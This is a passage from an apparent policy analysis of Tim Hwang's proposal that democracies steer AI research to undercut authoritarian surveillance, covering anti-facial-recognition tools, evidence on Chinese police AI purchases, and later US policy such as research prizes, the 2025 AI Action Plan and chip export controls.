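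Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the two sides act. Once someone has copied a photograph, its owner cannot change that copy, but the company can try new models on it for years until one works. The protection therefore has to defeat every future model. The tools may also put their users at risk. The researchers built a detector that identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision, and they warn that police could target people for trying to hide.

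The experiment's conditions were more favorable to the user than those in a surveillance state would be, because a government that issues identity cards already has an unaltered photograph of nearly every adult. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive facial recognition rather than better software. That advice is reasonable in a democracy but offers little to the people Hwang wanted to help.

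Clothing that confuses a camera is a better prospect. The police must choose their system first and the wearer can then adapt to it, an advantage that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. But the wearer may lose this advantage if the police keep their recordings. In a separate test, the researchers made altered images that fooled the leading image-recognition models of 2015 and found that these images had almost no effect on much later models. A pattern that works at a protest today might likewise fail when the police run the stored video through next year's model. The protester also has no safe way to find out whether the pattern works.

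Hwang's claim about patching is therefore wrong for the tools that alter photographs and only partly right for disguises, which may protect the wearer on the day but not afterwards.

### Would a regime spend less?

The claim about motive depends on how regimes respond when control fails. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, provides the closest evidence. It combines 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial recognition companies.

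First they asked whether unrest led to purchases. They compared each prefecture with itself over time and found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local slump, might have caused both, so they also looked only at unrest that they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China. This gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

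Next they asked whether the technology worked. They could not simply compare places with more and less AI, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead they tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect where police already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate comes to roughly:

*effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock*

Here the AI stock measures how far a prefecture's past police purchases of AI are above the average, in standard deviations. The effect of the weather is 0.92 at the average stock and 0.69, about a quarter smaller, at one standard deviation above it. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the effect fell by more than half. AI that other government offices had bought made no significant difference, which suggests that the reduction came from surveillance and not just from a modern local administration.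 However, the estimate for AI alone is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level.

These results support Hwang's starting point. Chinese authorities buy AI for political control, and it appears to help them achieve it. The purchases also help the industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. If regimes lost interest in surveillance AI, Chinese developers would probably be hurt.

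The study does not test whether exposing the technology's weaknesses would make regimes lose interest in it. If anything, its findings suggest the opposite. Unrest is a sign that existing controls have fallen short, and local police responded to it by buying more of the technology.

A made-up example shows why a regime might react to unreliable cameras in the same way. Suppose police want a 95% chance of spotting a suspect who crosses a city, and each camera on the route has an independent chance *p* of recognizing him. With *n* cameras, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

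*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If *p* is 0.8, the police need two cameras. If a disguise lowers *p* to 0.5, they need five, so they buy more equipment. The plan becomes impractical only when *p* is very low. At 0.1, they would need 29 cameras and might well go back to informers. A disguise that fools one camera may fool every camera running the same model, in which case the police would also have to buy different models. Either way, Hwang's strategy needs a very effective tool, because a moderately effective one could lead the police to spend more.

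Hwang partly allows for this, and counts any extra spending on resilience as a cost to the regime. But the regime would also benefit from that spending, because a country that learned to build vision systems that are hard to fool would have better technology for drones and cars too. Hwang himself expects such research to improve the safety and security of AI generally.

China's recent history also suggests that visible failures do not deter the government from investing in digital control. Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, note that recorded dissent has kept rising as digital control has deepened, and that heavy censorship and surveillance did not prevent the 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns. This is consistent with the finding that facial recognition dampens unrest, since there might have been more protests without it. But if imperfect results discouraged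 Beijing from investing, there should be some sign of it by now.

Publicity may have more effect outside China. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI surveillance helps governments that are still becoming authoritarian more than it helps China, which already had neighborhood committees and a dense network of local officials. A government choosing its first system has not yet spent the money, so a public demonstration that a product is easy to fool could stop a Chinese company from making the sale, even if it changed nothing in China.

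## How the idea has fared in US–China strategy debates

American strategists have cited Hwang's report more than they have debated it. Few people have directly criticized the terrain strategy or defended it in detail. Governments have since adopted some policies that resemble parts of it, but this is weak evidence that they got the idea from Hwang.

### Who cited the report

Andrew Imbrie's *Competitive Strategies for Democracy in the Age of AI* cites Hwang's report and makes a very similar recommendation. Imbrie wrote the paper during the COVID-19 pandemic for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. In 1972, the strategist Andrew Marshall advised the US Air Force to match American strengths against Soviet weaknesses. Imbrie applies this advice to China and names five areas in which democracies should extend their lead: hardware, data,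 talent, innovation and rule-setting. Under data, he recommends research that makes personal data less relevant to AI, such as one-shot learning (in which a system learns from a single example) and advanced simulations.

This advice closely matches Hwang's first target, but Imbrie cites Hwang only for more on how the United States can compete in AI generally, and does not credit him with the advice on data. Imbrie also recommends that democracies pool their non-sensitive data for particular projects, such as biosecurity and predicting when machines will need maintenance. He counts "large and diverse pools" of data among the strengths of America's allies, and by his count the United States has security guarantees with 52 countries and China with one. Imbrie therefore sees data as at least partly an asset that the allies have not yet combined, whereas Hwang sees it as a handicap that research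 should shrink.

The other clear citation is in an endnote to Chahal and colleagues' study of small-data methods. They write that if big data does give China an advantage, democracies have all the more reason to use small-data techniques "to reconfigure the competitive landscape", a phrase that echoes one of Hwang's. But most of the benefits they list have nothing to do with China. Small-data methods can help small organizations compete with large ones, weaken the incentive to collect personal information, and spare the US Defense Department some of the work of cleaning up disorganized records. An agency could fund the research for any of these reasons without accepting Hwang's strategy.

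Both citations come from people close to Hwang. Imbrie was a CSET researcher, CSET published the small-data study, and Hwang's acknowledgments credit Imbrie and Helen Toner, one of Chahal's co-authors, with commenting on his drafts. Hwang's colleagues evidently took the idea seriously, but it is much less clear how many people outside that circle did.

### Technology that favors democracy

At President Biden's Summit for Democracy in December 2021, the White House announced a series of "International Grand Challenges on Democracy-Affirming Technologies". It wanted inventions that would support democratic values "asymmetrically", reasoning much as Hwang had that democratic and autocratic governments get different value from new technology.

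The United States and Britain would run prize competitions for privacy-enhancing technologies, with a pool of $1.6 million. The Open Technology Fund, an American organization that supports internet freedom, would back tools to get around online censorship, including apps that let people exchange messages and files when a government shuts down the internet. The US embassy in Madrid and IE University would hold a competition for startups in fields such as responsible AI and government transparency.

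The privacy prizes fit Hwang's second target fairly well. He hoped people would let developers use their data if the developers could not read it, and American officials spoke in similar terms. According to a commentary carried by The Living Library, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw privacy technology as a way to protect people "while still delivering the value of big data". But that plan uses more data, and none of the announced challenges aimed to reduce the need for it. The anti-censorship tools share the purpose of Hwang's third target but work differently. An app that passes messages from phone to phone does not exploit a weakness in an AI system, and it would be just as useful against a government without AI.

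The sums were also small. An early draft of Kyle Myers's study of American medical research put the cost of a modest change in one scientist's topic at about $1 million a year. Prizes work differently from grants, and machine learning may be cheaper to redirect, but $1.6 million was still unlikely to change the field's direction.

Tarun Chhabra, then senior director for technology and national security at the US National Security Council, presented the plan at a conference just before the summit. He is another of the people Hwang thanks for comments on drafts, but neither the White House announcement nor the account of Chhabra's remarks in Science|Business' *US to push 'democracy-affirming technology' with prizes and research projects* (2021) mentions Hwang.

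Science|Business instead traces the term "democracy-affirming technology" to *Linking Values and Strategy*, a 2020 report from the Alliance for Securing Democracy. Chhabra and Sullivan both sat on the report's 30-member task force, according to the Alliance's press release. The report names "explainable and low data artificial intelligence" as something democracies should pursue, which covers two of Hwang's research areas. Chhabra may have brought the idea to the task force from Hwang's draft, but it is equally possible that Hwang took it from Chhabra, or that both picked it up from conversations in Washington at the time.

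Besides Hwang, another possible source is the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In December 2020 it urged the government to fund privacy technology through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the Open Technology Fund. All three took part in the challenges a year later.

The organizers of the summit's launch event called it "an untested proposition" that technology built on democratic values could be as powerful or profitable as the alternatives. It was still largely untested in 2025. That April, CNAS complained that democracies had been slow to develop counterparts to China's authoritarian systems and lacked a clear idea of what they wanted. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, found that mainstream machine-learning research still gave only limited attention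 to safeguards such as differential privacy and federated learning. If so, the gap in privacy research that Hwang wanted governments to fill was still there five years later.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, also supports some of the research on Hwang's list, but for different reasons. It proposes that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against attack. The plan argues that developers do not understand how advanced models work, and that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. Hwang wanted interpretability so that a hesitant public would accept AI, while the plan is concerned mainly with the military's hesitation.

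The same plan conflicts with Hwang's other two targets. It describes high-quality data as a national strategic asset, warns that rivals have moved ahead in collecting scientific data, and calls for the United States to build the largest and best scientific datasets in the world. This accepts the contest over data that Hwang hoped to make less important. Hwang also wanted to help people fool the AI systems of authoritarian governments, whereas the plan's goal is to make American systems impossible to fool. Research on robustness can serve either purpose, but published defenses would also help the Chinese police protect their systems.

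The United States still funds some of the research Hwang recommended, but it has not adopted his strategy. This matters for his argument because he thought scattered work on interpretability, fairness and privacy needed a common geopolitical purpose. An agency that funds interpretability for defense will probably favor explanations that satisfy a military officer over ones that satisfy a resident whose street the police keep patrolling.

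### Restricting chips

American policy has relied much more on limiting China's access to computing power than on steering research. Imbrie had listed hardware first because democracies dominated the production of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of both to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing WIRED, reports that much of the key work on these controls came from a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at CSET, which published Hwang's paper.

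Officials might prefer chip controls to research programs, which may take a decade and whose results anyone can read. A government can issue an export rule within months and exempt its allies.

The controls have kept growing. Chinese companies could get around the early ones by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, so a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares two sites, not two countries, and Epoch notes that China has plenty of energy.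 But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

Chip controls could make Hwang's first target, research on data-saving methods, more effective. Chinese laboratories can read the published research too, but many of these methods need more compute, so a country short of chips gains less from them.

The shortage of chips under export controls gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find methods that use less compute, and distillation lets them copy some of the results that other developers paid for. The controls, which are aimed at the largest data centers, also do little about facial recognition, where the evidence for the data advantage Hwang describes is best, because it takes far less computing power than a leading language model.

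Supporters of the controls also differ from Hwang on who is ahead. Hwang thought that democracies started from behind. In a policy paper on how the AI competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies start from great strength and mainly have to avoid "squandering" it by letting American chips help China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its description is more accurate for language models, while Hwang's is more accurate for surveillance.

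### Doubting the authoritarian advantage

Others think the handicap Hwang wants to remove is exaggerated. Chahal and colleagues say they wrote partly to show that China's supposed data advantage is smaller than people often assume. Imbrie later made a similar argument about AI as a whole in *The New Fire*, a book he wrote with his CSET colleague Ben Buchanan. According to Democracy Digest, they call it too fatalistic to think that AI will benefit autocracies at the expense of democracies. They consider the outcome far from settled, which agrees with Hwang's view that people can still shape the technology. But the less AI favors autocracies to begin with, the less there is to gain from reshaping it, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

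In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace go further, arguing that AI can seriously weaken autocratic regimes by reinforcing the rulers' own ideology. A ruler who suppresses criticism has trouble finding out what people think and may hope machine learning will help. But frightened citizens hide their opinions, so the system is trained on data that repression has already distorted. Its output seems to confirm official beliefs, the government acts on them, and the next round of data is even more distorted. Democracies have harmful feedback loops of their own, but a free press, courts and elections make them easier to notice and correct.

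This is a serious objection to part of Hwang's first premise, because easily accessible data is less useful if the people it describes are pretending. The objection is strong for systems that try to measure loyalty or public opinion but weak for facial recognition, since people don't change their faces under political pressure. It also doesn't remove the motive for spending, because a ruler who doesn't know that his system misleads him has no reason to stop paying for it.

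Hwang suggests software for spreading false data, which might protect some citizens. But if Farrell, Newman and Wallace are right, it could also be dangerous, because it would further confuse a government that already misjudges its own people. They warn that democracies will have to deal with the deluded regimes that result. Hwang considers the harm such tools might do to useful AI systems, but not what a badly informed nuclear power might do.

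### Rejecting the race

Other critics object to the competition itself. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The usual reason for racing is that the winner would gain overwhelming military power, but they argue that this is also a reason not to race. A rival that expected to lose might go to war first, developers in a hurry might lose control of what they built, and the concentration of power could destroy democracy in the winning country. They conclude that governments would do better to cooperate, provided that each can trust the others to hold back.

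Hwang wrote about much more ordinary systems, and competition over few-shot learning is unlikely to start a war. The danger to democracy is relevant to his argument, though, because he wants democracies to compete without giving up the values they are defending.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) addresses that problem more directly, arguing that policymakers who treat AI leadership as a matter of national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies have learned to use this argument. When the government asked for comments on what became the AI Action Plan, Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.

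Hwang meant his strategy to prevent this kind of deregulation, but a lobbyist who wants privacy law repealed could quote his account of how it holds democracies back. Hwang argues that better research will make repeal unnecessary. That research takes years, though, and the lobbyist can ask what the country should do in the meantime.

Six months before the CSET report came out, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the arms-race framing "both wrong and counterproductive" in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They accepted that China was strong in AI and that the United States should lead, but added that leading "does not mean winning." They described machine learning as a large toolbox and could not see what it would mean for a country to win at it. They wanted official talks with China and Russia about AI safety, military uses and the control of nuclear weapons. They also wanted Chinese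 and American researchers to work together on problems such as climate change and pandemics, and worried that talk of an arms race would make it harder to share data and software.

The 2020 report has a different tone. It attributes the phrase "arms race" to "some commentators", but it sets out what democracies must do "to win". The alliances it proposes are among democracies, and it makes no proposals for working with Beijing.

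Some of the change is only in emphasis. The 2019 article's toolbox becomes, in the 2020 report, a "family" of techniques that Hwang thinks governments can steer. His first two targets are also compatible with cooperation, since a democracy can publish a way to train models on less data, or to explain what they do, without harming China. The third is harder to reconcile with the article, because Hwang wants democratic governments to equip people living under authoritarian regimes to counter surveillance, and to put machine-learning researchers in touch with activists who resist it. Beijing would regard that as an attack on its political system. During the Cold War the United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while funding Radio Free Europe, so a government might be able to do both, but Hwang does not explain how in the 2020 report.
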